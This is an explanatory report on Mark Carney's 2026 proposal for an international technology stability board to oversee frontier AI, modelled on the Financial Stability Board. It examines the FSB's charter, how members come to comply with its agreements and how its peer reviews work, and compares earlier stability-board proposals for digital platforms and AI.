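# The Financial Stability Board as a model for Mark Carney's proposed technology stability board

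## What did Carney propose, and where did the idea come from?

In September 2026, Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, proposed a technology stability board, an international body that would help oversee artificial intelligence. No such body exists. Carney took the name and the model from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of large economies, set up the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis, to coordinate the national authorities responsible for banks and markets and to watch for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The FSB has no legal power over its members and relies on agreement, publicity and peer pressure.

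The debate around the proposal is mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and look for weaknesses in a bank's computer systems, so its uses fall under many regulators, but none is responsible for the model as a whole. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may be ordinary the next, and governments have no agreed test for which models qualify.

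### The interview of 14 September 2026

Carney made the proposal in an interview with Bloomberg News on Monday, 14 September. In *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails*, Platt and Dobby (2026) quoted him as saying "There's a need for coordination" and that "a technology stability board, in our view, along the lines of" the FSB "would make sense". He also spoke of "an opportunity" that he predicted would mean "greater value creation and greater value delivery to people", though it is unclear from the quotation whether he meant the board or AI itself.

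The two reporters were paraphrasing Carney when they wrote that the body would help oversee AI and ensure that it is safe. The only task in his quoted words is "coordination", which could mean anything from a yearly meeting of ministers to a permanent staff drafting rules that thirty countries then adopt.

The FSB monitors the financial system for weaknesses, coordinates the committees that write international financial standards, and runs peer reviews, in which officials from its members examine one another's rules and publish the results. Carney named none of these activities in the quoted remarks. Since he used to chair the FSB, it is reasonable to infer from his phrase "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board" that he has them in mind.

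He was equally brief about membership, and did not say which officials would take part or whether the companies would have seats. The FSB brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international financial institutions and groups of regulators, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Those authorities are finance ministries, central banks and market regulators, which nearly every large economy had long before 2009. AI has no comparable set of existing authorities. Some countries have an AI safety or security institute, a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to regulate them. Others divide the work among several ministries or do not do it at all.

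Carney also did not mention powers, money or a date. He used the word "ultimately" before naming the board, which suggests a long-term goal with no schedule. The phrase "in our view" presents the board as the Canadian government's position rather than a passing thought of his own.

### Carney's years at the FSB

Carney was governor of the Bank of Canada during the 2008 crisis and later of the Bank of England. He succeeded Mario Draghi as FSB chair in November 2011 and began a second three-year term in November 2014, as WatersTechnology's *Carney Reappointed FSB Chairman* recorded. He stayed until late 2018, so his tenure covered most of the period in which governments turned their post-crash promises into rules.

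One example of coordination from those years is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that identifies each party to a financial transaction in the same way everywhere. It addressed a problem exposed by the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, when trading partners and supervisors struggled to work out which of the bank's many legal entities owed money to whom. WatersTechnology credited the FSB with helping to put the code into use, because the board established the foundation and the central operating unit that administer it. No country could have done this alone, since a national identifier would have been of little help with a bank that operated across borders.

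Carney also used the FSB to address a risk that began outside finance. In December 2015 it set up a task force on climate-related financial disclosures, chaired by Michael Bloomberg and with members from the private sector. In 2017 the task force published recommendations on how companies should report what climate change might cost them. The recommendations were voluntary at first, but several governments, including Britain's, later wrote them into their own rules. So by 2026 Carney had already seen the FSB's method applied once in an unfamiliar field. However, the task force still dealt with information for investors, and the bodies that had to act on it were financial regulators, whose support an AI board would not have.

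Carney regards the FSB arrangement as a success, which is why he wants to copy it. Before the G20's Hamburg summit in July 2017, he wrote to its leaders that the reforms had addressed the fault lines that caused the financial crisis, and he pointed out that large banks had much more capital. He had helped to run the programme he was assessing. His claim also covered everything the G20 countries had done, including standards that other committees wrote and laws that national parliaments passed, so it doesn't establish how much the FSB itself contributed.

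Carney had been moving towards the comparison for some months. In June 2026 he compared dependence on a few AI systems to the links between banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The setting in September 2026

Two weeks before the interview, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and current chair of the FSB, told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Fitzgerald (2026) reported the warning on 31 August in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system, Bank of England*. Bailey was concerned about what the new models could do to the financial system, whereas Carney proposes using a method from finance to oversee AI. The two positions are compatible, but the FSB chair's warning about AI is not evidence that the FSB's design would work for AI.

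Platt and Dobby reported that, at the same time, leaders of major AI laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were saying that development of the most advanced systems must slow down to keep AI from slipping beyond human control and doing catastrophic harm. President Donald Trump dismissed the calls for guardrails and attacked Amodei for making them. Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, later that month. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, described the mood as "a frenzy of headlines about AI safety".

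The proposal was a change of tone for Canada. Under the previous prime minister, Justin Trudeau, the industry minister had described Canada as possibly the first country to introduce AI legislation. When Carney took over in 2025, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, promised not to "over-index" on regulation and said Canada would not act alone if the United States and China were uninterested, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. The government then focused on the economic gains from AI.

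An international board fits that earlier stance in some ways. It would spare Canada from regulating alone, and Carney's talk of "value creation" would fit in a speech by Solomon. But Solomon had made Canadian action depend on the interest of Washington and Beijing, and in September 2026 Washington was showing none. Ottawa still went ahead. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI as Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that in the week after the interview, Canada was one of 20 countries that issued a joint statement at the UN General Assembly calling for stronger oversight of AI.

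At about the same time, two Canadian executives gave their views on AI safety at a Milken Institute event in Toronto. Platt and Dobby reported the executives' remarks alongside Carney's, but did not present either man as responding to him. The remarks are useful mainly as a sign of what Canadian business wanted from AI oversight that month.

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models and competes with the American laboratories. He objected to Amodei's request for temporary waivers of antitrust law, which would let competing companies discuss safety. Gomez pointed out that these laws exist to prevent cartels, and said the request "should raise a huge red flag" about the motives behind it. He added that he did not want to play down the risks of the technology. But *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged predictions of doom that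 same month at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference.

Gomez then described the oversight he would accept. He wanted a process for arriving at the right regulation, with advance testing of models and a role for an "independent third party" that belongs to no single country and that no single company dominates. This is much more specific than anything in Carney's quoted remarks, and it doesn't match the FSB very well. The FSB is international, which meets part of the demand, but it is made up of public authorities, so it is hardly a third party. It also neither inspects banks before they open nor approves their products. A technology stability board that did what Gomez asked would need laboratories, or at least access to other people's, and the authority to see a model before its release.

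His objection to the waivers points to one attraction of Carney's model. If rival companies may not lawfully agree on safety measures among themselves, public officials can coordinate those measures for them. Carney did not make this argument in the published quotations.

Dave McKay, the chief executive of the Royal Bank of Canada, had a different concern, that the most powerful AI tools were reaching users outside the United States only selectively. He said that uniform access to them would be a key part of safe AI over time. His reasons were defensive as well as commercial, since a country needs the most advanced tools to "make sure you're cyber safe as a society and as an economy". McKay knows the FSB's work because it affects his bank. In 2017, when Carney was chair, the board added Royal Bank to its list of banks whose failure would endanger the global system and which therefore face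 stricter rules.

A body of this type would have difficulty securing access. The FSB can urge its members to supervise a bank more strictly, but it cannot make a company serve foreign customers, let alone make a government permit exports. McKay's request for the strongest systems to reach Canada sooner is also in tension with the laboratories' request for those systems to arrive more slowly. A board with a mandate for "stability" would have to decide which of these goals the word covered.

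### What Carney added in November

Carney returned to the subject at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where he was more specific. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) summarised a report by the news agency AFP that he had proposed two starting points for cooperation: developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. This is the closest he has come to listing the board's functions.

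The two starting points, monitoring methods and shared lessons from incidents, are modest, which is probably why they were chosen. Countries can work on monitoring methods without first agreeing on what makes a model dangerous or how to respond to one. Sharing lessons is harder because someone has to admit that an incident occurred, but neither step commits a government to limit its own companies. The AFP report, as relayed by EconoTimes, did not identify who would organise the work or explain how countries would take part. Neither starting point included peer review or common standards, so the idea that a technology stability board would have them still rests on the FSB's example.

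He said more about the dangers. Canadian Press reporters at the summit quoted him, in BNN Bloomberg's *Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China’s growth a model for Canada* (2026), as saying that "the absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk". He cited risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) opens with the same list. That range is much wider than the FSB's. A bank run and a failed clearing house both end in somebody not being paid, which financial authorities have statistics for. An engineered pathogen and an election distorted by fabricated video have little in common except that AI might contribute to both, and different ministries deal with them using different evidence.

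Carney also told reporters that he had shared with Xi "our views on a model for how this governance can be developed", but he did not describe the model. It may well have been the technology stability board, given his remarks two months earlier, but that connection does not appear in the reports. According to the official Canadian account of the meeting, the two sides agreed to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. As EconoTimes noted, the account identified no coordinating body or timetable.

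### Earlier stability boards

Most proposals for a global AI institution have been modelled on bodies other than the Financial Stability Board. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Others looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses scientific evidence, or to the International Civil Aviation Organization. By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a research institute in Washington, judged that "the search for a single institutional solution has faded", because the problems were too varied and the politics too complicated for one body. The idea of copying the financial model had fewer supporters but was older, and it originated in Canada.

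Robert Fay, a former Bank of Canada official at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Waterloo, Ontario, proposed a Digital Stability Board in *Digital Platforms Require a Global Governance Framework* (2019). He focused on large internet platforms and the data they collect, with AI as one part of the subject. He saw each country writing its own rules for companies that operated everywhere, and he thought a body like the Financial Stability Board, set up after the 2008 financial crisis, would help. The new board would coordinate standards and policy in areas including privacy, algorithmic accountability, social media content, competition and election integrity. It would assess the weaknesses the technology was creating and advise on what regulators should do about them. It would also pass its findings to other organisations, notably the World Trade Organization, whose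 rules predate the trade in data. Fay and Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, took the proposal to the G20's network of think tanks in 2021.

Fay's design addresses two questions that Carney has left open, namely what the board would do and how it would handle national differences. It would focus on standards and on assessing vulnerabilities, much as the FSB does, and would aim for common principles that each country could adapt to its own values and customs. That flexibility would make it easier to join, but it would also be a weakness in frontier AI, where a developer may be able to release a model from whichever country has adapted the principles most leniently. Fay was writing three years before ChatGPT, about companies whose harms were already visible and mostly gradual, so he had less reason to worry about a single release doing damage everywhere at once.

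Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *The AI Power Paradox*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023. The board was one of three new arrangements. A scientific panel would establish the facts about AI, the United States and China would negotiate limits as in arms control talks, and the board would deal with any disruption that occurred despite these efforts.

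Bremmer and Suleyman called their general approach "technoprudential", after the banking term "macroprudential". Bank supervisors ordinarily check whether each bank is sound. Macroprudential policy deals with the system as a whole, since banks that each look safe may all have lent against the same falling house prices. It aims to catch such dangers early without blocking useful lending. Bremmer and Suleyman wanted governments to treat AI the same way, by looking for risks to global stability while leaving room for innovation. National regulators and international standard-setting bodies would support the board, which would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises or keep them from spreading.

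The two men departed from the FSB model by arguing that the board should deal directly with the largest technology firms, because these firms matter to geopolitical stability as the biggest banks matter to financial stability. They also proposed giving the board a power that no financial body of this kind has. If somebody put an extremely dangerous model online for anyone to download, the board should be able to take it down or direct national authorities to do so.

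That last provision would make the institution different in kind from the FSB, which can embarrass a member that delays but cannot give it orders. States would have to grant a takedown power by treaty or an equally firm commitment, and copies of a model may survive on thousands of private machines after the original has been removed. Bremmer and Suleyman borrowed the FSB's name and its way of thinking about risk, then added the enforcement power it lacks. It is unclear from Carney's reported remarks whether he would do the same.

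| Question | Carney (September and November 2026) | Digital Stability Board (2019) | Geotechnology Stability Board (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Technology", with AI as the case in hand | Platforms, data and AI | AI and its effect on geopolitical stability |
| Tasks | Coordination; as starting points, monitoring methods and lessons from incidents | Common standards, assessment of vulnerabilities, advice to regulators | Preventing and containing AI crises |
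| Dealings with companies | Not stated | Mainly through standards that countries adapt | Direct |
| Power to give orders | Not stated | None on the FSB pattern | Removal of extremely dangerous models |

The idea reached the United Nations soon afterwards. Bremmer joined the secretary-general's advisory body on AI in October 2023, and that December its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, suggested that a "techno-prudential" model, similar to the macroprudential model in central banking, might bring the same kind of stability to AI. The report mentioned this only briefly and did not propose an institution to carry it out. When the advisory body finished its work in September 2024, it recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and an exchange for AI standards, among other measures, but not a stability board.

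Whether Carney drew on any of this is unknown. His published remarks credit nobody, and after seven years in charge of the FSB he would hardly have needed a think tank to suggest the idea. The earlier designs are most useful as a list of the choices he will face if he drafts a detailed plan for the board, though they offer little help on how to deal with the United States and China. Bremmer and Suleyman's plan assumed that the two countries would find reasons to work together, but by late September 2026 Bremmer thought they appeared to be heading for confrontation over AI, as he wrote in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026).

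## How does the Financial Stability Board work without legal force?

The FSB is a standing meeting of officials who agree on what each of them will try to do at home. It cannot license a bank, fine one or overrule a parliament. Its members have still carried out much of what they agreed to do after the 2008 crisis. Anyone who wants to copy the FSB for AI needs to know how much of this progress came from the FSB itself and how much from the institutions it coordinates, many of which are decades older.

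### From the Forum to the Board

The FSB replaced a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum. In the late 1990s the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 group of rich democracies asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of Germany's Bundesbank, how national supervisors and international institutions could work together more closely. He recommended a forum where they would meet. According to the FSB's history, the G7 endorsed the plan in Bonn in February 1999 and the Forum first met in Washington that April. The German supervisor BaFin's *Financial Stability Board* (2024) describes the Forum as partly a response to the Asian financial crisis. Its task was to coordinate the writing of international financial standards, and Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) credits it with bringing together, for the first time, most of the committees that wrote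 them.

The Forum had been meeting for nine years when the 2008 crisis came, so regular meetings were clearly not enough. In his foreword to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Randal Quarles, the American central banker who succeeded Carney as FSB chair, described how a few large institutions collapsed and economies around the world suffered almost at once. He blamed excessive risk-taking, inadequate rules and borrowing hidden inside complex financial products. Governments then took on more debt to pay for rescues. Supervisors had mostly examined firms one at a time, within their own borders, even though contracts tied those firms to others abroad.

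In November 2008 the G20's leaders called on the Forum to admit more countries. China, India and Brazil were not members. At the London summit on 2 April 2009 the leaders replaced the Forum with the FSB, which had a wider membership and a broader mandate. Timothy Geithner, then the US Treasury secretary, called the new board a fourth pillar of the world's economic architecture, alongside the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Unlike the other three, the FSB is not based on a treaty.

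### The Charter

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) sets out the FSB's rules. G20 leaders endorsed it at Los Cabos, Mexico, and it replaced the original 2009 version. Under its opening article, the FSB coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies. These bodies are committees, such as the Basel Committee for banks, that write rules which their members then put into national law or supervision.

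The FSB's tasks under the Charter include looking for weaknesses in the global financial system, sharing information, helping authorities prepare for the failure of a large cross-border firm, and running early-warning exercises with the IMF. It also reviews the work of the standard-setting bodies to check that they deal with the right problems in time and leave no gaps. It may develop standards itself where no other committee covers the subject or an issue affects several parts of finance.

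The Financial Stability Board's members come from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union. Each jurisdiction's members are specific authorities. Canada's are the Department of Finance, the Bank of Canada and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks. The number of seats reflects the size of a jurisdiction's economy and financial markets, so the United States and China have three each and Singapore has one. Four international organisations, including the IMF and the World Bank, are also members, as are six international committees and standard-setters. Private companies are not members, but the chair may invite them to particular sessions after consulting the members.

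The plenary makes all formal decisions by consensus. It brings together central bank governors, heads of regulatory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or in some cases their immediate deputies. A steering committee moves the work forward between meetings. Four standing committees prepare the plenary's work, one each for vulnerabilities, supervisory and regulatory policy, the implementation of standards, and the budget. The chair serves for three years and may serve a second term.

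The permanent staff, called the secretariat, numbers only a few dozen people, some of them on loan from member authorities. They work in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and provides much of the FSB's funding. This arrangement is formally temporary, as the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* describes a service agreement that the two bodies renew every five years. The secretariat organises the work of much larger agencies, because it is too small to supervise the world's banks or even write most of the rules for them.

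The FSB's Charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Article 23). In January 2013 the FSB became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law, as part of what it described as a gradual approach to putting the institution on a firmer footing (FSB, 2018). This gave it legal personality, which lets it sign contracts in its own name, but did not make the plenary's decisions binding on any government.

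Although the FSB has no legal force, its members commit to pursuing financial stability, keeping their financial sectors open and transparent, implementing international standards, and taking part in monitoring. They also agree to periodic peer reviews, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* calls an obligation of membership. The reviewers draw on public reports from the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which teams from the IMF and the World Bank examine a country's financial system. The FSB therefore gets much of its evidence from organisations that have the staff and the treaty relationships to collect it.

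The Charter provides no penalty for a member that breaks these commitments. The plenary decides who belongs, but since it acts by consensus, a member could presumably block its own expulsion. In the extreme case of Russia, the finance ministry and central bank are still members but have agreed not to take part until further notice.

Countries outside the FSB have less say over standards that may still affect them. Six regional groups connect the board with about 70 other jurisdictions, by the FSB's count in June 2026, though these have no vote in the plenary. New Rules for Global Finance, a coalition that campaigned for more inclusive economic institutions, argued in its *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* that all of them should be invited to consider membership, and that the plenary could stay manageable if groups of countries shared a seat. Choosing members would be harder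 for a technology stability board, because there is no agreed list of the countries that matter most to AI safety, and a widely available model could harm countries that host no developer.

### One reform from request to rule

The standard on total loss-absorbing capacity shows how the work is divided. It is meant to make a failing bank's investors, rather than taxpayers, pay for its losses. It applies to the world's systemically important banks, those whose failure would endanger the wider financial system. These banks must raise part of their money from shareholders and lenders who know that, if the bank fails, the authorities can write off their claims or turn debt into shares.

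At Pittsburgh in September 2009, the G20's leaders asked the FSB for ways to deal with failing financial groups without the disruption and public rescues of 2008. The FSB proposed a package of measures, which the leaders endorsed at Cannes in 2011. As part of this work, the supervisors on the Basel Committee devised a method for identifying banks whose failure could cause such disruption. The FSB and the committee have used it every year since to name 29 or 30 banks.

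The FSB drafted the loss-absorbing standard with the Basel Committee and published the final text in November 2015. From 2019 each bank would need loss-absorbing funds worth at least 16 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, rising to 18 per cent from 2022. The FSB (2015) also set a second minimum, which ignores the risk weights, of 6 per cent of the bank's exposures, rising to 6.75 per cent. Banks based in emerging economies, in practice Chinese ones, got several more years to comply. That concession is typical of decisions made by consensus, since China could have blocked the standard and the other members wanted it to cover China's enormous banks eventually.

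As chair, Carney then presented the standard to the G20 leaders for endorsement. In his letter of November 2015, he told them that countries now had to put the necessary laws and regulations in place. The next year, the Basel Committee added a rule for banks that hold other banks' loss-absorbing debt, because a failed bank's losses could otherwise spread to them.

At that point no bank had a new legal duty. The Federal Reserve created one for American banks in December 2016, using its existing powers under US law. The European Union's member governments and parliament passed legislation in 2019. Canada's parliament gave the authorities power to convert a failing bank's debt into shares, and the Superintendent of Financial Institutions set the requirement for the country's largest banks in 2018. China issued its rules in 2021.

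Finally, the FSB checked whether the reform had been carried out. Quarles and his colleagues found that every member jurisdiction that is home or a key host to one of these banks had issued the requirement, except Brazil. In 2023 the FSB estimated that all the banks subject to the full minimum in 2022 were meeting it. So the reform did what it was designed to do, but it took about 13 years from the leaders' first request, and legislators and national regulators took the decisive steps. The FSB supplied a common text and a timetable, and gave each government some assurance that the others were acting too.

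Its recent work on AI follows a similar pattern. The United States, which held the G20 presidency in 2026, requested a report on how financial institutions can adopt AI responsibly. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told an FSB event that Federal Reserve staff and the secretariat were both preparing to take in comments on the draft (*Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The finished report has 12 practices for financial institutions to consider, according to *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'* (Hodge, 2026). A government that chooses the subject and lends the staff presumably has considerable influence over the result, even in a body that decides by consensus.

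National control also means that conflicts between countries' rules can surface late. In *A Medium Term 5-10 Year Vision for the Financial Stability Board*, the Harvard law professor Hal Scott (2023) proposed that governments routinely send the FSB draft rules that would affect other countries, so that other members could comment before the rules took effect. The Charter does not require this. Early notice would be more useful for AI than it is for banking, because a developer may release several models in the time it takes to pass one law.

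### Why members comply

Members comply partly because the FSB decides by consensus. Each has agreed to every recommendation, at least at the time, so none can later complain that the others outvoted it. Quarles wrote that the FSB's work depends on the expectation that members will follow through because they agreed. But officials who accept a recommendation in Basel still have to persuade a finance minister, a legislature and often an angry industry. A promise to foreign colleagues is a weak argument with these audiences, so members need other reasons to comply.

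The most basic reason governments cooperate through the Financial Stability Board is that they are exposed to each other's mistakes. A government that lets its banks take wild risks may damage its trading partners, as nearly all of them learned in 2008. Each country therefore benefits when the others tighten their rules. But it may benefit even more if the others tighten their rules and it doesn't, so shared exposure better explains why governments want an agreement than why they keep one.

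Denying access to markets comes closer to a sanction. A bank that wants to open a branch abroad needs the host country's permission. Since 1991 the Federal Reserve has had to consider, before admitting a foreign bank, whether its home authorities properly supervise the whole banking group. A country that ignores international standards therefore puts its banks' applications at risk. The standards are soft law, meaning commitments that states are expected to carry out but that are not legally binding internationally. Under American law, however, they have serious consequences for foreign banks that need access to the US market.

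Reputation and investors also put pressure on members to comply, though it is difficult to say how much. The FSB publishes its findings about members, which can embarrass finance ministries that are behind. Investors may charge a bank more to borrow if they doubt the rules it follows. An FSB evaluation in 2021 found signs in market data that investors considered the reforms of large banks credible. This suggests that investors pay attention to whether a government would rescue a bank, but it is much weaker evidence that they punish a country for missing an international deadline.

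Officials also come to trust one another. In a 2012 report to the G20, the FSB said it wanted to preserve a "collegial spirit of mutual trust" among its senior members. Trust helps supervisors plan for the failure of the largest banks. For each of these banks, the home authority and the main foreign authorities meet in a crisis management group, where planning depends on confidential information. A supervisor will hesitate to give that information to somebody who might leak it or use it to favour a local competitor.

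Scholars disagree about how strong these pressures are. Chris Brummer, an American law professor, argued in *Soft Law and the Global Financial System* (2012) that financial soft law is more coercive than it looks, because markets, concern for reputation and institutions such as the IMF push countries to comply. In his view, governments choose informal agreements largely because treaties take years to ratify and are hard to amend when markets change. Stavros Gadinis, in *The Financial Stability Board: The New Politics of International Financial Regulation* (2013), put more weight on finance ministries. Independent regulators had dominated earlier networks of this kind, but the FSB involved elected governments much more closely. That should help when a reform needs legislation, but it also makes the FSB more vulnerable to a change of government.

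Pierre-Hugues Verdier was more sceptical in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He pointed out that regulators answer to their own legislatures and public, so they will defend national interests when these conflict with a common standard. Networks of regulators can work well when every country gains from using the same rule and none gains by departing from it. But they struggle when a rule burdens some countries much more than others, or when a country can gain by quietly breaking it, and capital requirements have both problems.

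Eric Helleiner, a Canadian political scientist, thought Geithner was exaggerating when he called the FSB a fourth pillar. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014) he stressed its lack of formal power and its tiny staff. He had already edited a collection on the question with Stephany Griffith-Jones and Ngaire Woods, *The Financial Stability Board: An Effective Fourth Pillar of Global Economic Governance?* (2010), which discussed the FSB's limited capacity and its standing with the many countries outside it. The collection was published by CIGI, the institute in Waterloo, Ontario, where Robert Fay later proposed a Digital Stability Board. CIGI had therefore published doubts about the model well before anyone there suggested copying it.

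The optimistic view has another difficulty. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996, in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, that states may comply with an agreement because it requires little they would not have done anyway. This may be true of the FSB, whose recommendations are usually general enough to leave governments room in carrying them out. Most governments can say they follow a text that permits almost any policy. The FSB's 2025 recommendations on borrowing by investment funds and similar firms leave so much discretion that Quarles expected monitoring to be particularly hard.

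The argument that soft law works only where interests already agree fits the FSB's record fairly well. After 2008 the G20 decided to move standard derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, onto safer and more transparent markets. The jurisdictions with the vast majority of the trading have done so. They also require firms to report their trades, but legal barriers still prevent authorities from sharing much of the data with each other. Governments wanted safer markets at home but were less willing to give foreign officials access to the records.

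The FSB has kept a list of systemically important banks since 2011. It first published a similar list of insurers in 2013, but suspended it from 2020 and dropped it in 2022, after the insurance standard-setting body had developed another way to assess the risks. A plan to identify other large financial firms, including fund managers, did not get past a consultation in 2015. Large fund managers had strongly opposed it. The FSB had the most success with banks, which were in a poor position to resist because they had needed the rescues of 2008.

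Agreement among governments is sometimes not enough either. Nobody has much reason to oppose the legal entity identifier, a code that the FSB helped to establish under Carney. By July 2025, 2.8 million of the codes were active, and firms use them widely in derivatives and securities markets. Adoption has been slow elsewhere because the code costs money and companies see little benefit in it.

The word "already" in the argument is too strong, however. China's largest banks are mostly state-owned, so China had less reason than Western governments to make private investors bear bank losses. It still accepted the loss-absorbing standard, with more time to comply, and later turned it into domestic rules. Negotiators can evidently enlarge a partial overlap of interests by changing the terms. It is harder to believe that the FSB could have created an overlap from nothing, and the existing overlap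 came largely from the crisis.

That source of agreement has weakened. Quarles and his colleagues found that implementation was highest for reforms members agreed soon after 2008, and that it has slowed worryingly since. As of October 2025, the United States, whose banks and markets matter most, had not finished adopting the last part of the Basel rules on bank capital. The reviewers suggested that the crisis being recent may have spurred the early effort, and that the pandemic may explain some of the later delay. The FSB published a second report from the review in October 2026 (Bank of Japan, 2026).

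### What the FSB stands on

Governments created the FSB to coordinate institutions that already existed but were working separately. Central banks and finance ministries are much older than the FSB, and the Basel Committee dates from the end of 1974. By 2009 financial officials also had common measures, such as the ratio of a bank's capital to its assets, and long practice in arguing about them. Carney's proposal takes the FSB as its model, so it matters which of these exist for frontier AI.

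| What the FSB relies on | In finance | Nearest counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities with legal powers | Supervisors that license, inspect and penalise firms | EU powers over providers of general-purpose models; elsewhere mostly institutes that test without regulating |
| International committees of specialists | Committees of supervisors for banks, insurers and securities markets | Technical standards committees and a network of AI institutes |
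| Outside assessment of countries | IMF and World Bank | None with similar access |
| Common measures | Accounts, capital ratios, cross-border banking statistics | Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, without an agreed scale |
| Control of market access | Host countries can refuse a foreign bank | Partial, chiefly through EU law |
| Political sponsor | G20 leaders and finance ministers | Summits and UN meetings, but no settled sponsor |

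The first row matters most. When the FSB's members agreed on loss-absorbing funds, the Federal Reserve could order American banks to comply. If the head of an AI safety or security institute reached a similar international agreement, in most countries they would have to ask developers to cooperate or ask the government for a new law. These officials might understand the technology very well but have little power to carry out what they agreed.

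A technology stability board could start before all of this is in place. The Financial Stability Forum had a much weaker design than the FSB, and a board for AI could likewise begin with meetings, shared information and the modest tasks that Carney listed in Shenzhen. It might encourage governments to create the missing authorities, since a country that wants a seat needs an authority to fill it. But the Forum at least had supervisors and standard-setting committees to invite, and it still did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

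Andrew Bailey set out the FSB's warning about frontier AI in an August 2026 letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He asked jurisdictions to prioritise steps to support the safe release of new models, and the FSB added that it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise. The recipients can tell a bank how to protect itself from a dangerous model, but in most of their countries they have no authority over the company that releases it.

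## Could countries review each other's oversight of AI?

FSB peer reviews need no treaty and no power over companies, so a technology stability board could copy them fairly quickly, as long as governments had some oversight of AI to review.

### How a review runs

The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017) sets out the procedure. A country review examines one or two topics in a single jurisdiction, while a thematic review examines one topic across all members. The standing committee on implementation chooses the countries and themes, and the plenary endorses the committee's list each year. The FSB aims for one or two thematic reviews a year and about three country reviews, enough to cover every member in eight years. A country can help shape the scope of its own review, but the committee makes the final decision.

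The committee's chair then picks a team from experts whom the members nominate. A country review team usually has three to five people and a thematic review team seven or eight, under a leader senior enough to sit in the plenary. Each expert's employer bears the cost, because the FSB has no independent source of funds. A thematic review takes each person six to eight weeks of full-time work, spread over nine to 12 months.

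Most of the evidence comes from a questionnaire, which authorities have two months to answer. Reviewers can also ask for laws, data and supervisory guidance. In a country review they consult IMF staff and make a short visit, and in a thematic review they invite comments from the public. The secretariat leads the drafting of the report, which makes recommendations but gives no grades. If a country has fallen behind, the report should distinguish a lack of capacity or legislation from a lack of will.

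The reviewed authorities see the draft, correct factual errors and may add a response. The committee then discusses it, and in a country review the country's own officials attend and speak first. The plenary gives final approval by consensus, which for peer reviews the FSB defines to mean that no single jurisdiction can block what a clear majority supports. A country that objects can have its disagreement printed. It can also ask the plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information, but not information that is merely embarrassing.

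The FSB publishes the report as soon as the plenary approves it. One or two years after a country review, the country sends the committee a short note on its progress. If it has done little, the committee can propose a letter from the FSB's chair, then a discussion in the plenary, or a public statement of the members' concerns.

### The crypto review of 2025

The FSB's review of rules for crypto-assets, which are digital tokens such as Bitcoin, is the closest precedent for AI because the technology was changing while the reviewers worked. In July 2023, the FSB published recommendations on crypto-assets and on global stablecoins. Stablecoins are tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar, and global ones are those that people could use across many countries. In February 2025, the FSB asked for public comments on how the recommendations were being implemented. It held two roundtables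 that summer and published the results on 16 October in its *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities*.

Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led a team of 13, which included officials from India, Saudi Arabia, Britain and the European Central Bank. The FSB (2025) sorted jurisdictions by how far they had got, counting the EU and its member states as one:

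| Stage reached by August 2025 | Rules for crypto-asset activities | Rules for global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial regulations | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Framework proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Framework final | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

The totals overstate the progress of FSB members because they include jurisdictions outside the FSB that volunteered for the review. Five of the 11 jurisdictions with final crypto-asset rules were volunteers, including Bermuda and Nigeria. Among the FSB members in the table, six of 18 had final rules for crypto-assets and three of 19 had them for stablecoins. Canada, where Carney was by then prime minister, had only partial regulations for both.

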